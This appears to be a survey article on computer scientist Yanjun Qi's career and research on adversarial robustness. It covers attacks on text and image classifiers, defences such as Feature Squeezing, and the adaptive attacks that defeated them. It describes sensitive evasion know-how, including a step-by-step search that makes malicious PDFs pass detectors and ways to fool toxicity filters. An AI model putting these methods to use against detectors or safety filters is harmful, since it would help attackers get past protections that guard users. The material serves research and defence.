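# Yanjun Qi on the adversarial robustness of language models and the safety of LLMs

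## Yanjun Qi's career and her security view of machine learning

Yanjun Qi, who also goes by Jane, is a computer scientist at the University of Virginia. She studies how machine-learning models fail on inputs chosen to make them fail. In her early security work, she mostly studied classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, such as malware and harmless files. More recently she has turned to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and to agents, which are language models that can call software tools and act on the results. Her publications began with video retrieval and include many years of work on biology as well as security.

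### From protein networks to Amazon

As an undergraduate at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Qi joined a faculty member's project on multimedia data mining and found that she enjoyed building mathematical methods for spotting patterns. She left in 2001 with bachelor's and master's degrees and moved to Carnegie Mellon University. Her PhD thesis there, finished in 2008, dealt with protein interaction networks, which involves predicting which proteins bind to one another from patchy laboratory evidence. According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), she then spent five years at NEC Labs America, an industrial laboratory in Princeton, before joining the University of Virginia as an assistant professor in August 2013. She became a tenured associate professor in August 2019.

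In *Computer Scientist Translates Data into Impact*, a University of Virginia profile from her years as an assistant professor, Qi said, "My research is motivated by the problems posed by a specific application." She hoped that each application would produce methods that also worked on similar data. According to the profile, she chose Virginia partly for the nearby medical school and partly for the computer science department's strength in privacy and security, which she thought mattered for health care.

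In January 2022 she went on leave to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, where she worked on Bedrock, the service through which companies use language models. She helped launch features that included guardrails, which are filters and checks placed around a model, separate from its training. Since February 2025 she has been both a professor and an Amazon Scholar, a role for academics who keep their university posts. Her homepage still listed both positions in December 2025. Her site also lists a spring 2026 course at Virginia, and her author page in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, lists several 2026 papers on agents, one with code in an Amazon repository. She very probably still holds both posts in late 2026, though this evidence doesn't confirm the Amazon one.

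### Reading the genome, and reading the model

Three papers from her Virginia group in 2016 and 2017 addressed a complaint from biologists that a neural network's correct prediction is of limited use to someone who cannot see what it is based on.

DeepChrome (2016) predicted whether a gene is highly or weakly active from histone modifications, chemical marks on the proteins that DNA winds around. It used a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along the region around the gene's start. To see what the network had learned, the researchers searched for the input it would score as most typical of an active gene, which gives one picture for a whole class of genes. AttentiveChrome (2017) made the same kind of prediction but added attention, a set of learned weights over the positions and marks, so a biologist can see which marks and positions were weighted most heavily for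 a particular gene. The Deep Motif Dashboard (2017) predicted whether a transcription factor, a protein that switches genes on or off, binds to a given stretch of DNA. Its saliency maps score each letter of the sequence by how much a small change there would affect the prediction.

A biologist can use the gradient, the rate at which a model's output changes as each part of the input changes, to find which letters matter, and an attacker who can see inside the model can use it to choose which ones to alter. Qi seems to have seen the two uses as related, since she later listed the Dashboard among her group's security tools. Explanations of a model's predictions can also be fragile. Sinha, Chen, Sekhon and colleagues, including Qi, reported in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) that swapping a few words can substantially change the explanation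 of a text model's prediction without changing the prediction itself.

### One word in a film review

A classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative might give "Best movie I've ever seen" a 94% probability of being positive. If someone replaces "best" with "greatest", the probability might drop to 38%, which flips the label to negative. (The percentages are invented.) The altered review is an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that the model gets it wrong, though a person would still read it correctly. The change, here the replacement of one word with another, is called the perturbation.

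In symbols, the classifier is a function *f*, the original review is *x*, and the attacker looks for a rewrite *x′* such that *f(x′)* ≠ *f(x)*. Replacing "best" with "worst" would meet this condition, but the label should change in that case because the meaning has changed. The rewrite must therefore also satisfy rules called constraints, such as keeping the meaning of *x* or its grammar. These constraints account for much of the subject's difficulty. John (Jack) Morris, who had just graduated from Virginia after working in Qi's group, explained why in Practical AI's *Attack of the C̶l̶o̶n̶e̶s̶ Text!*, a podcast episode from 2020. An attacker can change an image's pixels by amounts too small for the eye to notice, and nobody disputes that the picture is still a panda. Any change to a sentence is visible, so people can disagree about whether it is harmless. Morris described two popular answers.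 One allows changes that keep the meaning, such as swapping in a synonym. The other allows small typos, such as "lvoed" for "loved", which he said fooled a surprising number of the best models of the day.

How the attacker finds "greatest" depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can see the model's internals and use the gradient to pick out the most influential word. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the outputs, so they delete each word in turn, note which deletion changes the score most, and try synonyms for that word until the label flips. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that end in the wrong output. The obvious remedy for a successful attack is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on data that includes adversarial examples with their correct labels. Morris called this the naive approach and the wider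 question of repair "a pretty open area of research".

The same vocabulary applies to language models, where a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. The one adjustment is that the attacker no longer needs to stay close to an original sentence. Any wording that gets the model to produce the forbidden content will work, so the space of possible attacks is much larger.

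### Why assume an opponent who adapts

Developers usually measure a classifier by its accuracy on test examples, which they set aside from the same source as the training data. This is a sensible way to predict performance when future inputs resemble past ones, but it is of very little use for predicting performance against someone looking for mistakes, because that person does not choose inputs at random.

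Suppose a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 test reviews correctly, an accuracy of 92%. An attacker then tries to flip each of those 920 labels by swapping words for synonyms and succeeds on 690, a success rate of 75%. Only 230 reviews are still labeled correctly, so accuracy under attack is 23%. The 92% is the chance that the model handles a typical review correctly, while the 23% is the share of reviews it labels correctly and for which this attacker found no damaging rewrite. The 23% is only an upper bound on the model's robustness, because a better attack might flip some of the remaining reviews.

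For the same reason, testing a defence only against old attacks is not enough. Suppose a website moderates comments with a toxicity classifier, a model that labels text as abusive or harmful. Abusive users get past it with misspellings, so the website adds a spell-checker. The users notice that their typos have stopped working and switch to correctly spelled synonyms, which a spell-checker leaves alone. A test that used only the old misspelled comments would miss this and suggest that the problem was nearly solved. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Security researchers treat it as the proper test because the defender usually has to commit to a defence first, while the attacker can keep probing and needs only one approach that works. Following an old rule from cryptography, they also tend to assume that the attacker knows how the system works, because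 designs rarely stay secret.

One objection is that much of the evidence on text models concerns tasks with no plausible attacker. Few people, for example, have a reason to disguise praise of a film as criticism. Morris accepted part of this objection. He distinguished robustness, by which he meant that a model has no obvious flaws in ordinary use, from safety against deliberate manipulation. He also agreed with a podcast host who compared adversarial examples for text to unit tests, the small checks programmers run on each part of a program. His clearest example of a real adversary was someone trying to get an abusive comment past a toxicity classifier. His distinction seems right to me. An altered film review that flips a model's classification is evidence of a fault in the model, but the fault becomes a security problem only where somebody gains by exploiting it.

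### The agenda in her own words

In the research summary accompanying *Dr Qi's Invited Talks on textattack*, Qi notes that natural language processing (NLP) systems are used in health care, law, commerce and social media, and calls it "essential to understand the robustness of deep NLP systems to adaptive adversaries". She describes the field as drawing on adversarial machine learning, language processing and software testing. She aims to show designers "how their NLP system performance degrades under evasion attacks" so that they can make safer choices before release.

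The tools she lists there follow the same plan. Some evade classifiers, including TextAttack, a software library for attacking text models, and a system that disguises malicious PDF files. Others detect attacks, as Feature Squeezing does for images, or try to harden the model. Her later talks took the same approach to a narrower application. Her keynote at a 2024 workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference covered robust language systems and better content moderation, the setting where an adversary is most plausible.

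### Courses

Qi puts much of her teaching material online. In spring 2024, while still on leave at Amazon, she taught a graduate seminar called "Generative AI - Risks and Benefits". Slides from the seminar reappear in the reading lists of the University of Virginia's *2025 Spring UVa CS Generative AI Seminar Lectures Organized by Given Order*. The slides cover topics ranging from surveys of language models and prompt engineering to WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

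Her spring 2025 seminar was broader. Student teams gave the lectures, and the other students had to submit a question on each assigned paper, according to the course rules (University of Virginia, 2025). The schedule on the University of Virginia's *Website for 2025 Spring-UVA-CS GenAI Foundation and Application Overviews* (2025) lists 31 dates. Two sessions in February covered jailbreaks, first of language models and then of models that also take images. Extra readings on guardrails for agents followed on 12 March, and a session on agent safety on 26 March. Most of the other dates covered how the systems work and what people use them for.

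By 2026 the whole course was about agents. The tentative timetable in *2026sp GenAI Agents Overview Course* (2026) schedules agent safety two days after agent evaluation. The University of Virginia's *Information for 2026 Spring UVa CS -GenAI-Overview* (2026) treats "Safety & Evaluation" as one component of an agent's architecture, alongside memory, planning and tool use.

### Students

Qi and the Virginia security researcher David Evans jointly supervised the PhD of Weilin Xu, who was first author of both the malware-evasion work and Feature Squeezing. Xu later joined Intel's research arm. In her publication list, Qi marks TextAttack, but not Xu's two papers, as work done under her primary supervision.

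Ritambhara Singh, first author of DeepChrome and AttentiveChrome, is now a tenured associate professor of computer science at Brown University. Jack Lanchantin, who led the Deep Motif Dashboard, became a researcher at Meta. Zeming Lin wrote his undergraduate and master's theses with Qi and published with her on predicting protein structure. He later founded EvolutionaryScale, which builds language models of proteins.

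Morris and Eli Lifland were undergraduates when they worked on TextAttack, and Qi supervised their final-year projects in 2019 and 2020. Morris went to Google as an AI resident and then to Cornell for a PhD, where he showed that an attacker can often reconstruct a text from its embedding, the list of numbers that a model uses to represent it. Lifland became a forecaster and co-wrote *AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Qi had no part in writing it.

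## Theory and experiments on malware and image classifiers

Between 2015 and 2018, Qi and David Evans wrote two papers with their student Weilin Xu for NDSS, a computer security conference. The first described an attack on malware detectors, and the second a defence for image classifiers. Over the same years, Qi's group developed a theory of why such attacks succeed and another defence based on it. The models in these studies were small by current standards, and later attacks broke the better-known defence, so the work is now mostly of historical interest.

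### Malicious PDFs that pass as harmless

A PDF file can carry code that exploits a flaw in the program that opens it. By 2015, researchers had built detectors that judge a PDF by its structure, without opening it, and reported very high accuracy on test files. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, attacked two of them, PDFrate and Hidost. PDFrate uses 1,000 decision trees, which vote on whether a file is malicious based on features such as its size and number of fonts. Its score is the share of trees that vote "malicious", and the threshold for labeling a file malicious is usually 0.5. Hidost checks which of 6,087 structural paths, such as the path to the list of pages, a file contains. Its designers had built it to resist evasion.

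The simulated attacker had black-box access, with a score for every file they submitted, and knew roughly what kind of features the detector used. The search resembled selective breeding:

1. The program made 48 variants of a malicious PDF by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing parts, with the new parts taken from three harmless PDFs.
2. It opened each variant in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, and checked that the file still tried to contact the same internet addresses as the original.
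3. It threw out the variants that had stopped working and ranked the rest by the detector's score.
4. It altered the most harmless-looking variants again, for up to 20 generations, until one passed as harmless.

The sandbox check matters because earlier researchers had mostly altered lists of feature values without producing a working file. They also tended to assume that an attacker could only add material because deleting any would break the malware.

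From an archive of 10,980 malicious PDFs, the team kept 500 that worked in the sandbox and that both detectors caught. The search found working variants of all 500 that evaded PDFrate, and did the same for Hidost. This took an average of 16 minutes per file against PDFrate and 5 minutes against Hidost on one desktop computer. Most of the discarded files had shown no network activity in the sandbox, so the selection probably didn't make the task much easier. The selection also exposed a weakness in Hidost, which recognised as malicious only 502 of the 1,384 working files that the team had unpacked and rebuilt, before any deliberate attempt at evasion.

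One file began with a PDFrate score of 0.998. After the program inserted pages from a harmless document, the score fell to 0.43, and the malicious code still ran. The most important change was the increase in the number of fonts from 0 to 70. Malware authors rarely put text in their files, so a PDF without fonts in the training data was very likely to be malicious. But the exploit works just as well with fonts in the file, and adding them takes the attacker almost no effort. When a detector relies on a feature that only correlates with malice, attackers have a reason to change that feature, and it stops being useful once they do.

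Xu and colleagues doubted that hiding the detectors' scores would be a sufficient defense, even though the search depends on them. For 388 of the 500 files, the variants that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate, so an attacker with a private copy of Hidost could usually have beaten PDFrate without querying it. Variants that evaded PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two files. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) used the same 500 files and detectors to test a search that needs no scores. The search counts how many changes it takes to flip the detector's verdict and how many to stop the malware working, and uses these counts instead.

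### When a classifier and a person measure similarity differently

In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016), Wang, Gao and Qi tried to explain in general terms why a feature like the font count is dangerous. They argued that earlier definitions of an adversarial example had neglected the oracle, their term for whoever or whatever decides the correct label. For photographs the oracle is a person, and for PDFs it can be a sandbox that opens the file.

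Write *f*₁ for the trained classifier and *f*₂ for the oracle. Each of them first extracts features from an input, using *g*₁ or *g*₂, and then applies a simple rule to those features. Each also has its own measure of distance between inputs, *d*₁ or *d*₂, which depends only on the features it uses. An adversarial example for an input *x* is then an input *x′* for which

*f*₁(*x′*) ≠ *f*₁(*x*),  *f*₂(*x′*) = *f*₂(*x*)  and  *d*₂(*g*₂(*x*), *g*₂(*x′*)) < δ₂,

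where δ₂ is a small number. In other words, the classifier's label changes, while the oracle gives the same label and finds the two inputs nearly identical. Wang and colleagues call a classifier "strong-robust" if this almost never happens:

P( *f*₁(*x*) = *f*₁(*x′*) | *f*₂(*x*) = *f*₂(*x′*), *d*₂(*g*₂(*x*), *g*₂(*x′*)) < δ₂ ) > 1 − η,

with η another small number. Their main theorem covers classifiers whose label stays the same under tiny changes to their own features, except at a negligible set of points. Such a classifier is strong-robust if and only if, for every pair of inputs,

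*d*₂(*g*₂(*x*), *g*₂(*x′*)) < δ₂  implies  *d*₁(*g*₁(*x*), *g*₁(*x′*)) < δ₁.

So whenever two inputs are close by the oracle's measure, they must also be close by the classifier's.

An invented example with two features shows how this can fail. Let *a* measure how harmful a PDF's behaviour is and *b* measure how few fonts it has. The oracle uses only *a* and labels the file malicious if *a* > 0, while the classifier labels it malicious if *a* + *b* > 0. In the training data *a* and *b* always have the same sign, so the classifier makes no mistakes there. Now take a malicious file with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. The attacker adds fonts until *b* = −2, which lowers the sum from 2 to −1, and the classifier labels the file harmless. The file has moved a distance of 0 by the oracle's measure, because *a* has not changed. By the classifier's measure it has moved 3, and it started only about 1.4 from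 the boundary where the label flips.

Wang and colleagues used the theorem to show that a single unnecessary feature is enough to destroy strong-robustness, however accurate the classifier is. A classifier that uses only some of the oracle's features can be robust but will be inaccurate. To be both robust and accurate, a classifier must use the same features as the oracle. They also suggested that an attack on one neural network often fools another because networks trained for the same task tend to pick up similar unnecessary features.

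The theorem is hard to use in practice because it requires the oracle's features and distance measure, and nobody can write down how a person judges the similarity of two photographs. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty and noted that most researchers use a simple measure of pixel change instead. The definition also ignores how hard an attack is. If the classifier's rule were *a* + 0.001*b* > 0, the attacker in the example would have to push *b* below −1,000, which may be impossible in a real file, but the classifier would still not count as strong-robust. As Wang and colleagues point out, a program that labels every file harmless counts as strong-robust, although it is useless. The theory is therefore better at explaining a known weakness than at finding one or measuring how serious it is.

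### DeepCloak

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *DeepCloak*, looked for the unnecessary features by experiment. They made an adversarial version *x*ᵢ′ of each training image *x*ᵢ and ran both through the network. For each feature in the layer just before the final classification, they added up how far the attacks had moved it:

*v* = Σ |*g*(*x*ᵢ) − *g*(*x*ᵢ′)|.

They then set the features with the largest totals permanently to zero. This requires no retraining, so it is cheap.

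Their main test used a 164-layer network and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Removing 1% of the network's 256 features raised its accuracy on adversarial images from 29.6% to 39.2%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%. Removing 2% raised adversarial accuracy to 42.3% but lowered ordinary accuracy to 91.3%, and removing more brought no further gain. The gains on other models were much smaller. Removing 1% of features added about one percentage point for each of two other CIFAR-10 networks and 0.2 points for a small network for handwritten digits.

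Even in the best case, the network still misclassified more than half of the adversarial images. The attack, the fast gradient sign method, was also quick and fairly weak. It changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the model's error. The team did not test an attacker who knew which features had been removed and could exploit the remaining ones.

*Adversarial-Playground* (Norton and Qi, 2017) presented a web tool to help people see how such attacks work. The tool generates adversarial images and shows their effect on an image classifier. Norton and Qi sped up one of the standard attacks so that the tool could respond quickly.

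### Feature Squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) detects adversarial images by simplifying the input, without changing the network. An image contains far more detail than is needed to recognise it, and an attacker can hide a perturbation in the excess. Removing that excess should barely change the prediction for an ordinary image, but will often return the prediction for an adversarial image to the correct class. A large difference between the predictions before and after simplification therefore suggests an attack.

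The system first makes simplified, or "squeezed", copies of the image. One method rounds the colours. At its most extreme, it turns every grey value between 0 and 1 into either 0 or 1. An attacker who moves a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 then gains nothing, because both values round to 0. Rounding does little against attacks that change a few pixels drastically, so another method replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks. For colour photographs, the team added a third method that averages similar patches.

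The classifier then makes a prediction for the original and for each copy. If *p*(*x*) is the list of probabilities it gives to the possible classes, the score for one copy is

score = ‖ *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*_squeezed) ‖₁,

which means the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. It runs from 0, for identical predictions, to 2, for complete certainty about two different classes. The system takes the highest score among the copies and flags the image if that score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the team chose a value that no more than 5% of the ordinary training images exceeded, so they didn't need any adversarial examples for this step.

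Suppose there are three classes: cat, dog and frog. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, the classifier gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and for the squeezed copy 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03. The score is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08. An attacker alters the photograph so that the probabilities become 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02, which makes it a dog. Squeezing undoes most of the damage and gives 0.80, 0.17 and 0.03. The score is now 0.77 + 0.78 + 0.01 = 1.56. The team's threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.1402, so the system would accept the first image and flag the second. (The probabilities are invented.)

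The team tested the detector on three image datasets, with up to eleven attacks on each and 100 images per attack. The attackers knew everything about the classifier but not about the squeezing.

| Images | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | False alarms on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
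| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

Detection rates for individual attacks often differed widely from the averages. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 98% to 100% of the successful examples from the Carlini/Wagner attacks, then the strongest known, but only 21% of those from the much older fast gradient sign method. Xu and colleagues suspected that the detector did worse on the older attack because it makes larger changes, and squeezing is best at removing small ones.

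The false alarms would also be a problem in practice. If a service received 10,000 ordinary photographs and 10 successful attacks a day, a detector with the CIFAR-10 rates would raise about 493 false alarms and catch about 8 of the attacks. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more attacks. When Xu and colleagues lowered the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28% to compare their system with a rival detector, the system caught only 62% of successful attacks.

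### How attackers got past it

In the short note *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (May 2017), the team reported detection accuracies of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10. A month later, He, Wei and colleagues broke an early version of the detector with an adaptive attack in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017).

The program written by He and colleagues searched for a small change that would fool the classifier on both the original image and its smoothed copy. If both predictions are wrong in the same way, the detector has no difference to find. Rounding was harder because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the search has no gradient to follow. They got around this by restarting the search from several random points and keeping the results that still worked after rounding.

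The attack succeeded on every image they sampled, 100 from MNIST and 100 from CIFAR-10, and they judged the changes to be still very small. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had an average detector score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for untouched photographs, which means the detector rated the altered images as less suspicious on average.

Xu and colleagues had not claimed that their system could withstand this. In the conference version of their paper, they wrote that robustness against an adaptive adversary "needs further investigation", and they advised against using a single squeezer as a defence. In response to the attack, they ran the code that He and colleagues had shared against the final MNIST detector, which had a far stricter threshold than the early version (0.0029 instead of 0.3076). The success rate fell from 100% to 68%, and to 24% when the attacker had to produce the class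 that the model considered least likely.

They also argued that many of the successful images no longer looked like digits. When they limited the change in each pixel to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a common limit for MNIST, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time. Randomising the point at which the filter rounds up or down cut the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%, but an attacker who planned for several rounding points at once raised it to about 47%.

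The reply is somewhat convincing for MNIST but leaves the question open for colour photographs. The team did not run the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because they lacked a version of one of their filters that the attack code could use. The stricter threshold also applied only to MNIST. For CIFAR-10, the final threshold of 1.1402 was looser than the 0.3076 that He and colleagues had already beaten, although the two detectors used somewhat different filters.

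Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, then beat the final detector on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 by increasing the strength of standard attacks, without tailoring any to the detector. In the Carlini/Wagner attack, one setting controls how far the wrong class must lead the others before the search stops. At 10, the value Xu and colleagues had used, the attack never got past the detector when it targeted the class next in order after the correct one. At 50 it succeeded on 98% of the CIFAR-10 images, and at 40 on 97% of the MNIST images.

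The MNIST attacks changed some pixels almost from black to white, so the 0.3 limit would have ruled them out. The CIFAR-10 results are more damaging, because a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method succeeded on all 100 images when any wrong class counted as success, and the largest change to any pixel in an image averaged only 7% of the brightness range. Sharma and Chen recommended that researchers test a defence at the highest attack strength for which the images still look right to a person. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), described Feature Squeezing as powerful against attackers who do not adapt, and noted that the method's own authors had not considered squeezing alone a reliable defence.

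## Experiments on text models: attacks, human judges and retraining

Researchers can limit an attack on an image with a number, such as the largest change to any pixel. Text has no obvious equivalent because words are discrete, and replacing "summer" with "winter" changes the meaning of a sentence. One early white-box method picked a word at random, shifted its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) in the direction that increased the model's error, and took the nearest real word. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that this word may have nothing to do with the original. Much of the Virginia group's work on text since then has been about what should count as a small change.

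### DeepWordBug

Gao and colleagues measured changes by edit distance, the number of letters that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Their attack, DeepWordBug, needs only black-box access. It begins by scoring each word's importance. One of its four scores is

R(*xᵢ*) = *F*(*x*₁, …, *xᵢ*, …, *xₙ*) − *F*(*x*₁, …, *xᵢ′*, …, *xₙ*),

where *F* is the model's output and *xᵢ′* is a marker meaning "unknown word". The other scores measure how much the output changes when the model reads one more word, working from the start of the text, from the end, or from both.

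The attack then misspells the highest-scoring words by swapping two letters or by replacing, deleting or inserting one, so that "artist" becomes "artsit" or "artst". A word-level model looks up each word in a fixed dictionary and treats everything missing from it as the same unknown word, so it can't recognize "artsit" as "artist", though a person still can.

The team tested the attack on eight datasets of news, encyclopedia entries, questions, spam, and Amazon and Yelp reviews. With 30 edits per text, the best scoring method reduced a word-level network's accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value, and a character-level network's by 48%. On news articles, the word-level network's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3%. Misspelling random words reduced accuracy by only 7% on average, so most of the loss came from choosing the right words.

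Thirty edits, however, misspelled about three-quarters of a typical news item, since the items averaged 41 words and the attack changed one letter per word. Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, objected that so many misspellings could change the meaning irreversibly. The spam result has a different weakness. About 70% of the unknown words in that dataset occurred in spam, so misspellings tended to make legitimate email look like spam, which is the opposite of what a spammer wants.

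Gao and colleagues tested the obvious defence, spelling correction. On news articles, an off-the-shelf corrector raised accuracy under a one-letter replacement attack from 12% to 75%. When the attack deleted two letters from each chosen word, the corrector raised accuracy only to 34%. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, instead trained a network to recognise corrupted words and placed it in front of the classifier. They tested it with BERT, a Google language model widely adapted for classification. A single well-chosen character change per text lowered BERT's accuracy on sentiment from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the word recogniser raised it to 75%. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) extended the idea beyond spelling with a model that learns to rewrite the whole input to remove the perturbation.

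### TextAttack

By 2020 researchers had published many attacks on text models, mostly with separate code and different test data, which made them hard to compare. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presented a software library that builds every attack from four interchangeable parts: a goal function, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method.

A companion study, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), by Morris, Lifland and colleagues, gave the formal condition for success. For a model *F* and an input *x* that it classifies correctly, an altered text *x*_adv is a successful attack if

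*G*(*F*, *x*_adv) = true  and  *Cᵢ*(*x*, *x*_adv) = true for every *i* from 1 to *n*,

where *G* is the goal function and *C*₁ to *Cₙ* are the constraints. The transformation and the search method do not appear in the condition, since they affect only how the attacker finds *x*_adv.

The library's introductory example is the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor", which a BERT classifier labelled positive with 99% confidence. An attack called TextFooler handles it as follows (the rejected candidate is invented):

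1. The goal function counts any label other than "positive" as a success.
2. The transformation proposes replacements for a word from among its neighbours in an embedding that places synonyms close together. For "perfect", these include "spotless".
3. The constraints reject unsuitable candidates. "Perfection" fails because it is a noun, and a sentence encoder, which turns whole sentences into lists of numbers, screens out rewrites that seem to differ too much in meaning. TextFooler also leaves common words such as "by" and "the" alone.
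4. The search method deletes each word in turn to see which matters most to the prediction, and then tries replacements in that order.

The result was "Spotless performance by the actor", which the classifier labelled negative with 100% confidence.

At publication, TextAttack included 16 attacks, including DeepWordBug, and 82 trained models to test them on. Half of the attacks used the same basic search method, which had been hard to see when each came with its own code. The library was still in use in 2024, when *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* noted that it implements many of the popular attacks. Qi's group also used it for most of its later text experiments.

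### What human judges thought of the attacks

TextFooler's published success rates were very high, but a success means little if the rewrite changes the meaning of the text. One successful attack changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A classifier that changes its label from positive to negative here is arguably correct.

In the reevaluation study, Morris and colleagues checked how often this happened with TextFooler and an older synonym attack, GeneticAttack. Both attacks were supposed to preserve meaning and grammar and to look unaltered. For each combination of attack and dataset, they randomly chose 100 successful examples and collected ten judgements on each from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, in random order, with the differences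 highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Earlier studies often asked how "similar" two texts were. Morris and colleagues avoided that wording because people may call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if one word reverses the meaning. They required an average rating of at least 4, which corresponds to "agree". TextFooler scored 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

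They checked grammar automatically with LanguageTool and found that 38% of the perturbations introduced errors (50% for TextFooler and 32% for GeneticAttack). Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". In a further test, workers saw a mix of original and altered sentences from film reviews and guessed which ones a computer had changed. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

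The team then built a stricter version of TextFooler, called TFAdjusted. It kept the search method but added the grammar checker and raised two similarity thresholds. Both thresholds use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. TextFooler had required only 0.5 between a word and its replacement. After asking workers whether particular swaps generally preserve meaning, the team raised this to 0.9. For embeddings of length 1, the distance between two words *u* and *v* satisfies

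‖*u* − *v*‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

so the change reduced the largest permitted distance from 1 to about 0.45. For whole sentences, the team generated examples at five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate them. They chose 0.98, where the judges on average agreed that the meaning had survived.

| Dataset | Meaning score, TextFooler | Meaning score, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
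|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | not tested | not tested | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | not tested | not tested | 95.1% | 14.8% |

In the last two datasets, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The attack success rate against BERT fell by between 71 and 88 percentage points, and the similarity thresholds caused nearly all of the drop. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than two points on every dataset. Removing the word threshold instead raised it to between 53% and 87%.

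This is good evidence that most of TextFooler's reported success depended on loose rules about preserving meaning. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a separate evaluation with human judges, also found that most attacks fooled the classifiers but often produced unnatural language and failed to preserve the original label. The new success rates probably make BERT look somewhat too robust, though, because a threshold strict enough to exclude bad swaps also excludes some good ones. TextFooler flipped the classification of one negative review by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would accept, and TFAdjusted found no attack on that review. The judges also often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten gave the most common answer.

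Chen and coauthors raised a different objection in their 2022 paper *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations Be Imperceptible?*, arguing that real attackers have little reason to write fluently. Someone who wants to get an insult past a toxicity classifier needs the target to understand it, and bad grammar does not prevent that. Morris and colleagues had already partly conceded the point. They gave the example of an illegally shared PDF, whose readers know it has been altered and do not care, and wrote that some settings may call for fewer or looser constraints.

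The objection does not justify TextFooler's original numbers, since dropping the grammar rule alone hardly changed the results. But it does limit what can be concluded about security from TFAdjusted's low success rates. A spammer can rewrite most of a message as long as the sales pitch survives, and can use misspellings, which neither TextFooler nor TFAdjusted tried. TFAdjusted's results give a reasonable idea of how often BERT fails on close synonyms, but they are a poor guide to how well it would resist a spammer.

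### Which search method to use

Loose constraints had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, which suggested that TextFooler had a better search method. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% versus 91.1% under TextFooler's constraints and 12.0% versus 10.6% under the strict ones. But it needed more than 40 times as many queries to the model.

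Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, extended this comparison to more algorithms. They ran every algorithm in three search spaces, each defined by a fixed source of replacement words and fixed constraints. They attacked BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on Yelp reviews, film-review sentences and sentence pairs.

Trying every rewrite is impossible. A text of *W* words with *T* possible replacements for each has (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1 rewrites, which for 20 words and 10 replacements is about 7 × 10²⁰. The algorithms differ in how they avoid most of these:

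- Greedy search with word ranking orders the words by importance once and then replaces them in that order. The number of queries grows in proportion to *W* × *T*.
- Plain greedy search reconsiders every word after each replacement, so its queries grow with *W*² × *T*.
- Beam search does the same but keeps the best *b* rewrites at each step instead of one, which multiplies the cost by *b*.
- Genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimisation maintain a population of rewrites and repeatedly combine the better ones.

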